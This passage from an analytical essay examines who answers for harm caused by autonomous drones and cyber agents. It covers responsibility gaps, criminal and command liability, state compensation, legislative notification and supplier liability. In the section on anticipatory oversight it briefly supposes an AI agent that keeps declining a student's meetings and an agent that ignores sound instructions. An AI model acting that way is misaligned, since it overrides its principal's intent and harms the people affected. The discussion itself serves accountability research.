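Sometimes one person was careless but investigators cannot tell who, and better records would help. In other cases, each person made a reasonable choice, but the choices were dangerous in combination. Complete records would then show that nobody was at fault, and the remedy is to put somebody in charge beforehand of how the choices combine. *The Accountability Surface of Militaries Using Automated Technologies*, a policy brief, encourages attention to such combinations by considering the decision to launch a weapon together with all the decisions that led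 up to it. Chateigner (2026), in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Military Operations*, proposes named accountability roles and audits with undisclosed tests. After examining eight cases from 1988 to 2025, he concludes that no single safeguard is sufficient.

### Moral crumple zones

People looking for someone to blame can also stop too early, at the person closest to the machine. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this problem after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A human operator who had little control takes the blame, and the technology appears faultless.

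One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the tubes that measure airspeed, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots reacted wrongly. Airbus knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the tubes, but not yet on this aircraft. French investigators listed training and the aircraft's feedback to the crew among the causes, while American headlines focused on the pilots. Elish traces part of the problem to certification rules. They count an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so when a handover goes wrong, only the pilot can officially have failed.

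In a responsibility gap, nobody bears responsibility for a harm although somebody should. A moral crumple zone is the opposite failure, where one person bears far more responsibility than their control over events justifies. A gap can lead to a crumple zone, because an institution that cannot find a responsible person may blame the operator instead. An army makes this more likely if it promises that "a human is always responsible" without saying which human. The Patriot crews of 2003 risked this kind of blame.

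Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave patients massive overdoses because of a software error that its technicians could not see. By the time the press reported the accidents, investigators had spent months tracing the fault to the manufacturer. Elish infers that crumple zones, in which operators absorb the blame for a system's failure, are most likely to form soon after a highly publicised accident. So an army that names a culprit within days of a strike deserves some suspicion.

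### Answering without being at fault

In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) separate the duty to answer for a harm from blame for it. Their main example is an agent that handles a research leader's correspondence. Checking every message would defeat the purpose of having the agent, and a periodic review may come too late for a student whose meetings the agent has kept declining. The leader must therefore exercise much of the control beforehand, which the paper calls anticipatory oversight. The person in charge, or principal, sets the agent's purposes, the limits of its authority, the considerations it must weigh and when it must refer a decision to a human. Afterwards, the principal inspects what the agent did and revises these instructions.

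A principal whose role includes guarding against a type of harm must answer when that harm occurs, even after taking every reasonable precaution. Baum and colleagues call this strict moral answerability, by analogy with legal offences that require no proof of fault. The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that people can answer for a harm only if they had an opportunity to respond to the reasons against causing it, which they lack when the harm is unforeseeable. Kiener replies that the principal had an earlier opportunity to respond, by taking precautions against harm of that type. Like the artillery comparison, this reply relies on the difference between foreseeing a kind of harm and foreseeing a particular one.

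The principal owes an explanation to the people whose interests the precautions should have protected. The principal may justify the instructions, or admit a defect in them and show why it was excusable. If neither succeeds, the principal may be blamed. If the agent ignored sound instructions, its provider must answer as well. Baum and colleagues reject the idea that responsibility is divided like a pie, so on their view each answers in full.

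This would satisfy relatives who want to know who made the decisions and why, but if the principal has a good justification, it would not satisfy those who want somebody punished. Sparrow's first premise combines these demands. The premise is plausible if "responsible" means answerable, but an army can then meet it by naming a principal who has the time and power to take precautions. If "responsible" means blameworthy, an army may be unable to meet the premise, but it is also much less plausible, because careful people sometimes cause deaths for which nobody deserves punishment.

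Answerability may still achieve little in practice. An army risks little by publishing an explanation unless an outside body can impose consequences for a bad one. The driver's family would also need recognised standing and money to demand an explanation, and Baum and colleagues accept that their framework cannot provide either. They warn that written instructions and inspection records can end up giving only the appearance of accountability. They also leave out cases in which several people share oversight, several agents work together or the principal is an institution, and the invented mission may involve all of these.

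### Whether the debate asks the wrong question

In *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI*, Schwarz (2026) thinks that a focus on making weapons comply with the law has pushed out ethics. Much work on "responsible AI" is about how to make a system meet legal requirements, but a lawful act can still be unethical. For Schwarz, responsibility is a relation between persons, which means answering to the people whom violence affects and treating them as humans rather than data points. She wants armies to ask whether their present conduct is "likely to propel us into a more violent future".

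For the lorry strike, this would shift attention from the drone's training images to the decision to acquire weapons that make it easy to attack in a valley full of traffic. But Schwarz's question cannot replace the older one. The driver's family would still want to know who sent that drone, and they would not learn this from a judgement about future violence. Schwarz herself sees responsibility as answering to people, which requires somebody who will answer.

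### The lorry strike

The table applies each view to the driver's death.

| View | Who is responsible or must answer? | What the verdict depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Matthias | Perhaps nobody | Whether the drones changed their own rules in use |
| Sparrow | The commander, as with artillery | Whether the drones had aims of their own, in which case nobody would be |
| Heller | Perhaps nobody, as with a soldier's honest mistake | Whether the drones make such cases more common |
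| Simpson and Müller | Whoever fell short of the required reliability or broke the limits on use | The drones' record over many missions |
| Champagne and Tonkens | Whoever accepted responsibility beforehand | Whether anyone had done so, and freely |
| Baum and colleagues | The commander, even without fault, and perhaps the supplier | Whose role included protecting traffic in the search area |

The last answer fits the case best. The type of harm was foreseeable, and the commander could have ordered the drones to return when the link failed. If a careful officer would have given that order, the commander was at fault in the ordinary way, and there is no responsibility gap. The operator lost contact at minute 40 and could do nothing at minute 95, so the operator should not be blamed for the commander's decision.

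Judging the supplier is harder, because one death cannot show whether the software was reliable enough. Simpson and Müller make the same point about an anti-malarial drug. If one patient hallucinates after taking it, regulators still need to know how many others took it without harm.

Chaining steps together mostly enlarges the old problem of many hands. Suppose each of the thirty steps in the earlier example meets a required standard of 98 per cent accuracy. Almost half of such missions would still contain an error, yet every supplier and officer could show that their step met the standard, and nobody set one for the whole mission. Software makes this worse by replacing people whom an inquiry could have questioned. A staff officer who ignored civilian traffic when choosing a search area could explain why, but a planning tool may leave no reliable explanation.

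The brigade could close this gap by making one officer answerable for the whole chain, with the authority to change or stop it. But strict answerability covers only harms that the officer's role included guarding against, so a new gap might open if an agent found a method so unlike anything the officer had considered that even the type of harm was unforeseeable. The lorry strike does not create such a gap, because attacking the wrong vehicle is an obvious risk of a drone that hunts vehicles. The damage to the hospital probably does not either, since regional networks often serve hospitals. But a cyber agent that is free to choose its own way into an enemy's systems is more likely to create one than a drone that can only choose among vehicles.

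## Criminal liability of operators and commanders

An officer can owe a victim's family an explanation without being at fault, but a court needs proof of fault to convict. The prosecutor has to show what the accused did and their state of mind at the time. Most war crimes require intent or something close to it. When a drone picks its own target 95 minutes after take-off, it is possible that nobody had the victim in mind.

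### Intent, knowledge and recklessness

The Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), sets out the usual mental element in Article 30. Unless the definition of a crime provides otherwise, the accused must have acted with intent and knowledge:

- For conduct, such as launching a drone, the accused must mean to do it.
- For a consequence, such as a death, the accused must mean to cause it or be aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events".
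- For a circumstance, such as the victim being a civilian, the accused must be aware of it.

The ICC's judges have interpreted awareness that a consequence "will occur" to require virtual certainty, so knowing that a death is likely is not enough.

Two of the statute's war crimes matter most here. One is intentionally directing an attack against civilians. A soldier who attacks a bus because he honestly mistakes it for a troop carrier does not commit this crime, however careless the mistake. The other is launching an attack knowing that it will cause civilian harm clearly excessive in relation to the expected military advantage.

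Additional Protocol I uses a looser word, requiring states to prosecute anyone who "wilfully" makes civilians the object of an attack, if death or serious injury follows. According to the ICRC's 1987 commentary on the protocol, "wilfully" covers recklessness but not ordinary negligence. The commentary describes recklessness as accepting that a result may happen without being certain that it will. The United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia adopted this reading in 2003, when it convicted Stanislav Galić, a general whose troops had shelled and sniped at civilians in Sarajevo. Lawyers in continental Europe call a similar state of mind *dolus eventualis*.

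Whether recklessness should also be enough at the ICC is disputed. Supporters argue that a commander who knowingly gambles with civilian lives deserves punishment, and that the parties to Protocol I had already accepted the wider standard. Opponents note that the definition of the crime includes the word "intentionally" and that Article 30 does not mention recklessness. They also worry that almost any attack in a city involves a conscious risk to civilians, so a loose standard might make officers criminally liable even when they respect the rule of proportionality. That worry is weaker if recklessness means taking an unjustified risk, as it does in many legal systems.

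The Asser Institute's *New publication autonomous weapons and the responsibility gap in the ICC statute* summarises an article by Marta Bo, who found that even the lower standard, *dolus eventualis*, could be insufficient in most situations where people work with autonomous targeting. Autonomy changes what these people perceive and understand. An officer who trusts the software too much may never think about the risk, and so cannot consciously accept it.

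### What a prosecutor must prove about the launch

The guilty state of mind has to exist when the accused acts. For the brigade's commander, that means the time of the order, not minute 95. A prosecutor who charged the commander with attacking civilians would have to prove that:

1. the commander ordered the launch;
2. the launch directed an attack at civilians, not an attack at launchers that went wrong;
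3. the commander had the required state of mind about civilians when giving the order;
4. under Protocol I, the attack caused death or serious injury.

The order named rocket launchers, so the second and third points would probably fail at the ICC. The earlier figures for a busy valley gave a 45 per cent chance of a mistaken attack, which is far from virtual certainty. No court has put a number on that standard, but if it were 99 per cent, the drones would have to inspect about 2,300 civilian lorries instead of 300 to reach it, at the same error rate of one in 500:

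1 − (499/500)^2,300 ≈ 0.99

Eight searches of the same valley would involve 2,400 lorries. A commander who ordered all eight could be virtually certain that a drone would attack a civilian lorry at some point, although the chance in any single search would be much lower. A court would probably not treat this as intent, since any long air campaign makes some mistaken attack virtually certain.

A 45 per cent risk would more than meet the recklessness standard, but only if the commander knew of it. A commander who had read the test results and counted the lorries would be more likely to be convicted than one who had done neither. Commanders can therefore benefit legally from not asking about the risk, though judges may infer that a commander who deliberately avoided the facts knew them.

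A commander can less easily claim ignorance after the first mistake. If the brigade learns that its drones attack lorries carrying pipes and sends the drones back to the same valley the next day with the same software and orders, the commander has knowingly accepted a specific risk.

An operator who still has a working link to the weapon could also be at fault for doing nothing. Asser Institute's *New publication failures to stop autonomous weapon systems as a war crime* describes Bo's example of a weapon set to attack tanks that instead goes after a bus full of civilians. If the operator sees this and does not press the abort button, the inaction may be criminal. But according to Opinio Juris' *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), liability for omission seems to be limited to crimes defined by a result. Protocol I requires death or serious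 injury, whereas the Rome Statute punishes the conduct of directing the attack. The operator might therefore be guilty under Protocol I but not under the Rome Statute.

### Command responsibility

Commanders can also be liable for crimes that they neither ordered nor wanted. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the prosecutor must prove that:

1. forces under the commander's effective control committed a crime;
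2. the commander knew, or in the circumstances should have known, that they were committing it or about to do so;
3. the commander failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or repress the crime, or to refer it for investigation and prosecution;
4. the crime resulted from the commander's failure to control the forces properly.

Effective control means a real ability to prevent or punish crimes, whatever the commander's rank. The words "should have known" introduce a form of negligence, which is rare in international criminal law. Protocol I is stricter and requires proof that the commander at least had information that should have led to the right conclusion.

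The third element is hard to prove when the commander is far away. In 2016 the ICC convicted Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese politician and militia leader, of murder, rape and pillage by troops he had sent to the Central African Republic. Two years later the appeals judges acquitted him by three votes to two. The majority thought the trial judges had paid too little attention to the difficulties of investigating troops in another country.

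Command responsibility requires an underlying crime, and this first element is missing with an autonomous weapon because a robot cannot form the intent that makes an attack criminal, according to a paper published by Rethinking SLIC. A comment about cyber operations on ICC Forum, a website for legal debate about the court, also notes that the ICC can try only human beings. Small Wars Journal writes that commanders "remain legally responsible for the actions of the systems they employ", which describes their general duty under the law of war but is too broad as a statement about criminal guilt.

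One proposal is to treat the machine as the commander's subordinate. The court would ask whether the attack would have been a crime if a soldier had carried it out knowingly, and then whether the commander should have foreseen it. This would encourage commanders to study test results before a launch, because ignorance would no longer be a defense. But the analogy has several problems. A commander cannot punish a drone, and cannot prevent anything it does once the communications link is lost. The court would also have to invent a state of mind for the machine, since the difference between a war crime and a mistake often depends on what the attacker knew. And the commander could be convicted of a war crime on proof of negligence, even though no human had intended one.

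Existing doctrine still covers the people who operate and command the machine. If a drone crew deliberately programs a market as the drone's destination, the crew commits the underlying crime. Its commander can be liable for failing to stop or punish the crew, even if software chose the exact point of impact.

### Charging the commander with an indiscriminate attack

A prosecutor could avoid the problem of the missing subordinate by treating the launch itself as the crime. An attack with a weapon that the attacker cannot direct at a specific military objective is indiscriminate. Protocol I makes it a crime to wilfully launch an indiscriminate attack knowing that it will cause excessive civilian harm. The Rome Statute has no separate crime of launching an indiscriminate attack, but in 2019 an ICC trial chamber accepted, in the case of the Congolese commander Bosco Ntaganda, that such an attack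 can count as an attack directed against civilians.

The closest precedent is the case of Milan Martić, the leader of a breakaway Serb republic in Croatia, who ordered rocket attacks on Zagreb in May 1995 that killed seven people and injured more than 200. The Yugoslavia tribunal found that the unguided Orkan rockets, fired from the edge of their range, could land about a kilometre off target. There were military sites in the city, but the rockets could not hit them reliably, so the judges inferred from the choice of weapon that Martić had attacked civilians.

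A weapon's error rate can therefore be evidence of intent, but only if it is high or the commander can foresee where the errors will occur. On the earlier figures for a busy valley, the brigade's drones would hit a civilian vehicle in about one strike in six. That is a bad rate, but the drones are still far from being a weapon that cannot distinguish civilian from military targets at all. If tests had shown that the software attacked every second lorry, the case would be much closer to Martić.

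In 2011 the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted the Croatian general Ante Gotovina, partly because it treated shells that landed more than 200 metres from any military target as signs of unlawful shelling. The appeals judges found no evidence to support that margin and acquitted him in 2012. A prosecutor who wanted to use a drone's error rate would need expert evidence of what rate was reasonable under the conditions of the mission.

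When the commander knows how badly a weapon performs, this route is better than stretching command responsibility because it rests on a decision a human actually made. It is of little use when a thorough test missed the fault.

### Military offences that need only negligence

Many armed forces can punish their members for carelessness. Under American military law, an officer can be guilty of dereliction of duty through neglect, and negligent homicide requires only a failure to take reasonable care. In Britain, the Armed Forces Act 2006 makes it an offence to perform a duty negligently, with a maximum sentence of two years.

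These offences fit the lorry strike better than war crimes do. A court would ask whether a careful officer would have sent the drones into a valley with civilian traffic, with orders to continue without a communications link. The prosecutor would not need to show that the commander had accepted the driver's death, or that a machine had a guilty mind.

Proving carelessness requires a standard of care, however, and armies have hardly begun to write one for AI. An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, describes an officer with 90 seconds to approve a strike recommended by an ally's software. Published Australian doctrine does not yet specify what standard applies to that officer. The article proposes questions for a lawyer to ask, including whether the target can be recognised as lawful without relying on the AI. If an army adopted such questions as orders,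 skipping them would be evidence of neglect.

The penalties are often light, and armies decide whether to impose them on their own people. In 2002 an American pilot, Harry Schmidt, bombed Canadian soldiers who were training near Kandahar and killed four of them. The Air Force first charged him with manslaughter but eventually treated the case as dereliction of duty, reprimanded him and fined him about $5,700. After an American gunship destroyed a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz in 2015, killing 42 people, the military disciplined 16 of its members but brought no criminal charges. It held that the attack was not a war crime because the crew and commanders had not known they were attacking a hospital.

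An enemy state generally cannot prosecute soldiers for these offences, because they have immunity for acts of war that are not war crimes. The driver's family would therefore depend on the brigade's own army to bring charges.

### The trial near Bakhmut

The Ukrainian case began in June 2026, when Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone manufacturer, told *New Scientist* in an interview that a military unit had tested ten autonomous quadcopters near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar about two years earlier.

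The drones had no individual target. According to the Ukrainian news site Glavnoe, the unit programmed them to fly three to five kilometres to a chosen part of the front and then search for targets. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI controlled Terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers* quotes Kokhanovskyy as saying, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead". Piloted drones later inspected the area and found, in his words, "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

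Public reports contain little information about what the unit knew at launch. It presumably believed that Russian soldiers held the area, but nobody has published its intelligence or said whether it looked for civilians. Several hundred civilians still lived in Chasiv Yar in the spring of 2024. It is also unclear whether the software could recognise a wounded or surrendering soldier.

There is little evidence. AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* reports that the drones sent back no video and had no other link. Kokhanovskyy was not there, and Kyiv has not confirmed the test. The unit may still have the programmed coordinates and the footage from the piloted drones, which would be the best evidence of where it sent the weapons and what they hit.

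If Kokhanovskyy's account is accurate and complete, it describes no obvious war crime, because enemy soldiers are lawful targets. A legal problem would arise if one of them had been trying to surrender. Protocol I makes it a crime to attack someone while knowing they are out of the fight, and nobody could have known that without a video feed.

A prosecutor might then consider charging another war crime, ordering that there be no survivors. Kokhanovskyy's words sound like such an order, but he was describing a product at a press event, and he did not command the unit. Using a weapon that cannot accept surrender would not prove the crime by itself, since artillery cannot accept surrender either. The prosecutor would need evidence that a commander meant to leave nobody alive, such as instructions to keep attacking the wounded.

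### The drone in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, a small fixed-wing Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48. *The New York Times* reported in August that the drone had no link to an operator. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) reports that Ukrainian specialists who studied the wreckage of this and similar drones found cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and that the drone was flying in a group of about six, none of which sent out radio signals.

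The specialists believe that a person programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station, where its software would search for propane tanks. The Insider reports that the drone never reached the tanks because it failed to steer around a building near the station and exploded there. The three people therefore died because of a navigation failure, not because the software identified them as a target.

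The people who launched the drone would have known they were sending explosives to a petrol station in a city. They may also have known how unreliable it was, since Ukraine says Russia had been testing such drones in Zaporizhzhia since May. Russian forces struck other petrol stations in the city during the same days. The Ukrainian news agency UNN reported that one of these attacks, on 9 July, killed one person and injured three. It is not known whether the drone used in that attack was autonomous.

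More physical evidence survives than from Bakhmut, but it may not come from the drone that killed the three civilians. Several drones failed to explode, and according to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), Ukraine recovered unencrypted images and code from them. Meduza reports that officials described the computer in the drone that struck the city, but that the *Times* did not show the wreckage of the one that killed the civilians. A defence lawyer would ask for proof that all the drones ran the same software. The published evidence also does not identify the crew, its commander or the order they received.

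Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, asks who intended these deaths and answers that the operators "selected a target category, not a victim". That is true of the propane tanks, but a person seems to have selected the petrol station. An ordinary petrol station is a civilian object unless it makes an effective contribution to the enemy's military action. Intentionally attacking a civilian object is a war crime under the Rome Statute whether or not anyone dies, so the prosecutor need not show that the crew had these three people in mind.

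If the station was civilian and the crew knew it, the crew could be convicted despite the missing operator, because it would have committed a crime by choosing that destination. The officers above it could also be liable under command responsibility. If the station supplied Ukrainian forces, conviction would be much harder, because the prosecutor would have to prove that the accused knew the civilian harm would be clearly excessive.

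Piloted drones are more likely to leave video evidence than drones without a link, which may destroy their only video when they explode. The UN Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine (2025) found that Russian drone attacks in and around Kherson amounted to the war crime of intentionally attacking civilians. T4P's *Legal Assessment of an FPV Drone Attack* describes one such attack in August 2026, in which the drone kept following a market trader after he held up his vegetables to show the pilot that he was a civilian. Video of such a pursuit is strong evidence of intent.

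### The charges against the brigade's commander

The table applies the rules to the death of the lorry driver in the invented mission.

| Charge | Main thing to prove | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Attacking civilians, under the Rome Statute | The commander meant to attack civilians | Acquittal, because the order named launchers |
| Attacking civilians, under Protocol I | The commander at least consciously accepted that the drones would attack civilians | Conviction possible if the commander knew the error rate and the volume of traffic |
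| Causing clearly excessive harm | The commander knew that the harm would be clearly excessive | Acquittal, unless the commander expected many more deaths |
| Command responsibility | A subordinate committed a crime | Acquittal, because no person under the commander intended one |
| Negligent performance of duty | A careful officer would have acted differently | Conviction plausible, because the search continued without a link |

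The operator who lost contact at minute 40 has a good defence to all of these charges, unless they ignored an earlier warning or disobeyed orders by setting the drones to continue.

Jain (2021) argues in *Autonomous cyber capabilities and individual criminal responsibility for war crimes* that it is hard to identify who carried out a cyber operation and, when the operation is autonomous, hard to find anyone with a guilty mind. In the hospital case, the brigade knows who started its agent, but an outside prosecutor might not.

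### Whether the law needs a new offence

Michael Schmitt, an American scholar of the law of war, argued in 2013 that existing law is enough to hold people accountable for war crimes committed with autonomous weapons. Someone who programs a weapon to commit war crimes is guilty of them, and a commander who knew or should have known about the programming and did nothing is guilty too. The same applies to anyone who chooses to use the weapon in an attack that amounts to a war crime. On this view, a machine that kills civilians through an unforeseeable fault leaves no more of a gap in accountability than a missile that kills them because its fin broke.

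Castellanos-Jankiewicz replies that rules based on individual intent do not work when a weapon is out of contact and nobody can check what it detected. International criminal law ties intent to a specific attack, so a commander whose system kills in a way nobody could foresee is unlikely to face trial. Castellanos-Jankiewicz calls for a treaty that places enforceable duties on states and makes companies liable, rather than for a new crime. Magdalena Pacholska, a legal scholar, also finds obstacles to individual responsibility but, according to the abstract, no unique obstacles to state responsibility.

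Others think the problem is enforcement. Slugger O'Toole's *Why a treaty on killer robots would not stop human safaris* (2026) points out that investigators of the Kherson attacks had more than 300 videos and 600 Telegram posts, and that the law already defines the relevant crimes. But a court would require proof beyond reasonable doubt that specific individuals committed them, as Janina Dill of Oxford University observed in ELAC's *The Observer Quotes Janina Dill in Article on Drone Strikes in Ukraine* (2025).

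No operator or commander is publicly known to have been prosecuted for harm done by an autonomous weapon, including in these two cases. The ICC has been willing to charge senior officers over remote strikes. In 2024 it issued warrants for four Russians, including the former defence minister Sergei Shoigu, over missile attacks on Ukraine's power grid, but Russia has not handed them over. The court can investigate crimes committed in Ukraine by either side, although Ukraine declared when it joined that for seven years it would not accept jurisdiction over war crimes by its own nationals.

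Schmitt's position is strong for Zaporizhzhia, where the crew's choice of destination could support a conviction, and for any commander who keeps using a weapon after learning how it fails. It is weaker for the lorry strike, because a commander who took a serious and avoidable risk with civilian lives would probably face no war crimes charge at the ICC. The alternative is a charge for a minor military offence, which the commander's own army may choose not to pursue.

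A new offence could close that gap by punishing anyone who launches an attack that kills civilians, if they were aware of a substantial and unjustified risk that it would strike civilians. It should cover all weapons, because otherwise a commander could avoid liability by sending a badly trained gun crew that was more likely than the drones to hit the lorry. It would also have to cover commanders who failed to obtain available test results, so that they could not avoid liability by not asking. States that would not accept binding rules on the weapons are unlikely to agree to this soon, but any of them could add the offence to its own military law.

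## Responsibility of states and of supplying companies

Even if a military court convicted the brigade's commander of negligence, the lorry driver's family would still have to seek compensation from the state that sent the drones or the companies that built them. A claim against either would not require proof that anyone meant to kill a civilian, but such claims usually fail for other reasons.

### Why a state answers for its armed forces

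A state acts through people, so the law needs rules about whose conduct counts as the state's. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, set these out in 2001 in its articles on state responsibility. The articles are not a treaty, but international courts apply most of them as customary law. A state is responsible when conduct is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. Neither condition requires intent, although a particular obligation may.

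Under Article 4, the conduct of any state organ, including an army, counts as the state's own. Under Article 7, this holds even if the organ exceeds its authority or disobeys instructions. When the brigade launches drones or starts a cyber agent, the act is therefore attributed to the state, even though software chose the lorry or the network.

Article 91 of Additional Protocol I applies the same idea to war. A party that violates the protocol must pay compensation "if the case demands", and is responsible for "all acts committed by persons forming part of its armed forces". Article 91 covers the launch of a drone because soldiers launched it, though a government might object that the drone itself is not a person. The United States never ratified the protocol, but it accepted a nearly identical rule in the Hague Convention of 1907.

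Article 8 covers people outside the state's organs, such as volunteers who fly drones for an army. Their conduct counts as the state's only if they act on its instructions or under its direction or control. The International Court of Justice set a demanding standard for this in 1986, when it held that the crimes of the Contra rebels in Nicaragua did not count as American acts, even though the United States had financed, organised and equipped the rebels and helped select their targets.

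Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026) argue in *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* that if the army fielded the system, Article 4 makes the state responsible, even if its own soldiers had lost control. Writers on autonomous weapons often apply Article 8 to the machine instead and ask whether the state controlled it, which Malik and colleagues say makes the case needlessly hard. Their argument seems right. The lost link at minute 40 may help the operator's defence, but not the state's.

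Proving a breach is harder, because the rules on attack set their own standards of care. The duty of precaution requires only what is feasible, and the rule of proportionality depends on the harm an attacker should have expected. If thorough tests had found no problem with pipes and any careful officer would have given the same orders, the state might have breached no rule in killing the driver, and it would then owe the family nothing. In the invented mission, the family has a good argument, since the brigade could have ordered its drones to return if the link failed. The hospital's patients would have to show that the brigade failed to check what else the network served, or that the harm it should have expected was excessive.

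### Compensation and "war torts"

Even when the breach is clear, victims can seldom find a court that will hear their claims. States owe the duty in Article 91 to each other, and most courts do not let individuals enforce it. If the family sues in its own country, the other state can plead immunity. The International Court of Justice upheld this immunity in 2012, when it ruled that Italian courts could not hear claims against Germany even for massacres and forced labour during the Second World War. The family could sue in the state that sent the drones, but many countries exclude such claims. American law, for example, bars claims that arise from the combat activities of US forces in wartime.

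Dutch law is more generous to claimants. In 2022 a court in The Hague held the Netherlands liable to relatives of civilians killed in 2007 when Dutch forces bombed a compound near Chora in Afghanistan. The government had not adequately explained why its forces considered the compound a military target. A state whose drones keep no record of what their sensors detected could be held liable for the same reason.

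Governments sometimes pay without admitting fault. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The crew believed a fighter was descending towards them, although the ship's Aegis air-defence system had recorded the aircraft climbing. Iran took the case to the International Court of Justice, and in 1996 the United States settled. It paid $61.8 million to the families of the 248 Iranian victims, with $300,000 for each wage earner and $150,000 for each of the others. Families without a government to press their claim usually receive much less. After the attack on the hospital in Kunduz, the American military paid about $6,000 for each person killed.

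In 2016, the American law professor Rebecca Crootof argued that international law needs "war torts". A tort is a civil wrong for which the victim can claim damages. The use of an autonomous weapon may seriously violate the law of war even though no person acted intentionally or recklessly. Nobody would then be guilty of a crime, but under Crootof's proposal the state would have to pay damages. In 2022, she extended the proposal to civilian harm from lawful attacks, which would also cover harm the brigade caused despite taking every feasible precaution.

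The size of a claim matters as well as the right to make it. On the figures assumed earlier, a search of the busy valley leads to an average of 0.6 mistaken attacks. Suppose each mistaken attack kills one person, and better recognition software would halve the number of these attacks for $50,000 per search.

| Payment per death | Expected bill per search | Saving if errors halve | Worth $50,000? |
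|---|---|---|---|
| $6,000, as after Kunduz | $3,600 | $1,800 | No |
| $300,000, as for wage earners on Flight 655 | $180,000 | $90,000 | Yes |

War torts would require armies to pay for civilians they kill by mistake, which now costs them almost nothing, and would leave the criminal law in place. A rich army might still budget for civilian deaths. The more serious difficulty is getting states to consent, because a state that claims immunity today has little reason to join a scheme under which it would pay even for lawful attacks while its enemy may never pay. States could start by paying fixed sums under their own law, without waiting for a treaty.

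### Notifying legislatures

Courts act only after harm has occurred, if they act at all. Malik and colleagues proposed in October 2026 that governments should have to tell a legislative committee within 72 hours of authorising any offensive cyber system that can start an operation without a person approving each engagement and that could affect civilian infrastructure. This duty would therefore apply to the agent that disabled the hospital's network, but not to the drones.

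The notice would confirm that the government had established internally which unit and commander were responsible, and that someone had assessed proportionality. It would also give the scope of the targets and the foreseeable side effects. The committee could question the officials who did the review in closed session, on the theory that keeping a false story consistent under questioning is harder than writing a false summary. Malik and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested this theory in classified oversight. The public would receive a redacted finding.

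The proposal is based on a distinction between two gaps in accountability. The first is that the software carrying out the attack cannot have criminal intent. The second is the time between authorisation and attack, which lets a commander deny knowing what the system would do. Both gaps are present if a commander releases a cyber agent for a month and it cuts off a hospital on day 20.

The paper is inconsistent about which gap existing law closes. It first says the law closes the gap in intent but not the gap in time, and then calls the gap in intent "more stubborn". Whether the gaps matter depends on who is accused. Neither prevents attribution to the state, because the authorisation is already the state's act, but both remain for the commander. In the case of Tihomir Blaškić, a Croat general in Bosnia, appeals judges held in 2004 that negligence is not enough for command responsibility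 and that the commander must have had information that gave notice of the crimes. Knowing what an agent is capable of may therefore not be enough to convict a commander, although the ICC's "should have known" test is broader.

Notification helps mainly by creating a dated record of what the commander and the government expected when they released the agent. If the notice listed no side effects and a hospital lost its network, the committee would know whom to question. The record could not establish intent if nobody had intended the harm.

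Secrecy would limit this oversight much more than the proposal's outline suggests. Malik and colleagues examined six democracies and found that the laws giving committees access to secrets often forbid them to look at current operations.

| Country | What stands in the way |
|---|---|
| United Kingdom | The committee and the prime minister must agree that the matter is not part of an ongoing operation |
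| Australia | The law excludes particular operations, whether past, current or proposed |
| France | The law withholds ongoing operations and the government's instructions about them |
| Germany | The committee oversees the intelligence services, not the armed forces' cyber units |
| India | The defence committee has no right to classified material |
| United States | The intelligence committees receive notice of covert actions, but not automatically of cyber operations under military command |

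Today, only the American congressional committees could receive notice of a deployment, and only for operations run under intelligence law. The Pentagon briefs other committees on military cyber operations once a quarter, but it must report certain operations to kill or capture particular people within 48 hours. One proposal would amend the cyber rule to require a notice for each deployment.

The paper's model for other countries comes from Canada, where a minister can postpone a review of an ongoing operation but must give reasons, and the review can go ahead when the operation ends. In the brigade's case, the committee would hold a record within three days, examine it perhaps years later, and tell the public only what the government agreed to release. This would not have protected the hospital, but it would put the record out of the brigade's reach, which most victims cannot count on now.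 The paper is right that the duty to report must arise from the authorisation itself, because a government that has to report only after an internal finding can avoid reporting by never making one.

### Claims against the companies

Product liability law lets an injured person sue a manufacturer even if the two have no contract. The usual grounds are that the product departed from its design, that the design was unreasonably dangerous, or that the manufacturer failed to warn of a danger. In some legal systems the victim does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. A European Union directive that member states must apply from 9 December 2026 treats software as a product. American courts are still deciding whether an AI model counts as a product.

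The lorry driver's family could claim that the drone's design was defective because the training images left it unable to tell pipes from launch tubes. They could also claim that the company knew of this confusion and failed to warn about it. Either claim could succeed against a company that sold the same software to a farm, but the outcome is different, at least in the United States, when the buyer is an army.

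In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the father of a Marine pilot sued the maker of a helicopter that had crashed into the sea. The pilot survived the impact but drowned, allegedly because the escape hatch opened outwards against the water. The Supreme Court held that a military supplier is not liable for a design defect if:

1. the government approved reasonably precise specifications;
2. the equipment conformed to them;
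3. the supplier warned the government about dangers that it knew of and the government did not.

The defence exists because the government chose the design, and its contractors would otherwise pass the cost of lawsuits on to it. This reasoning suits a hatch better than a language model, because no official specifies how a model will respond to every image or instruction, and an army that buys a commercial model has often chosen very little of its design. A court could therefore find that the first condition is not met. The third condition protects the public only from dangers the supplier already knows about, so it gives a company little reason to look for new ones.

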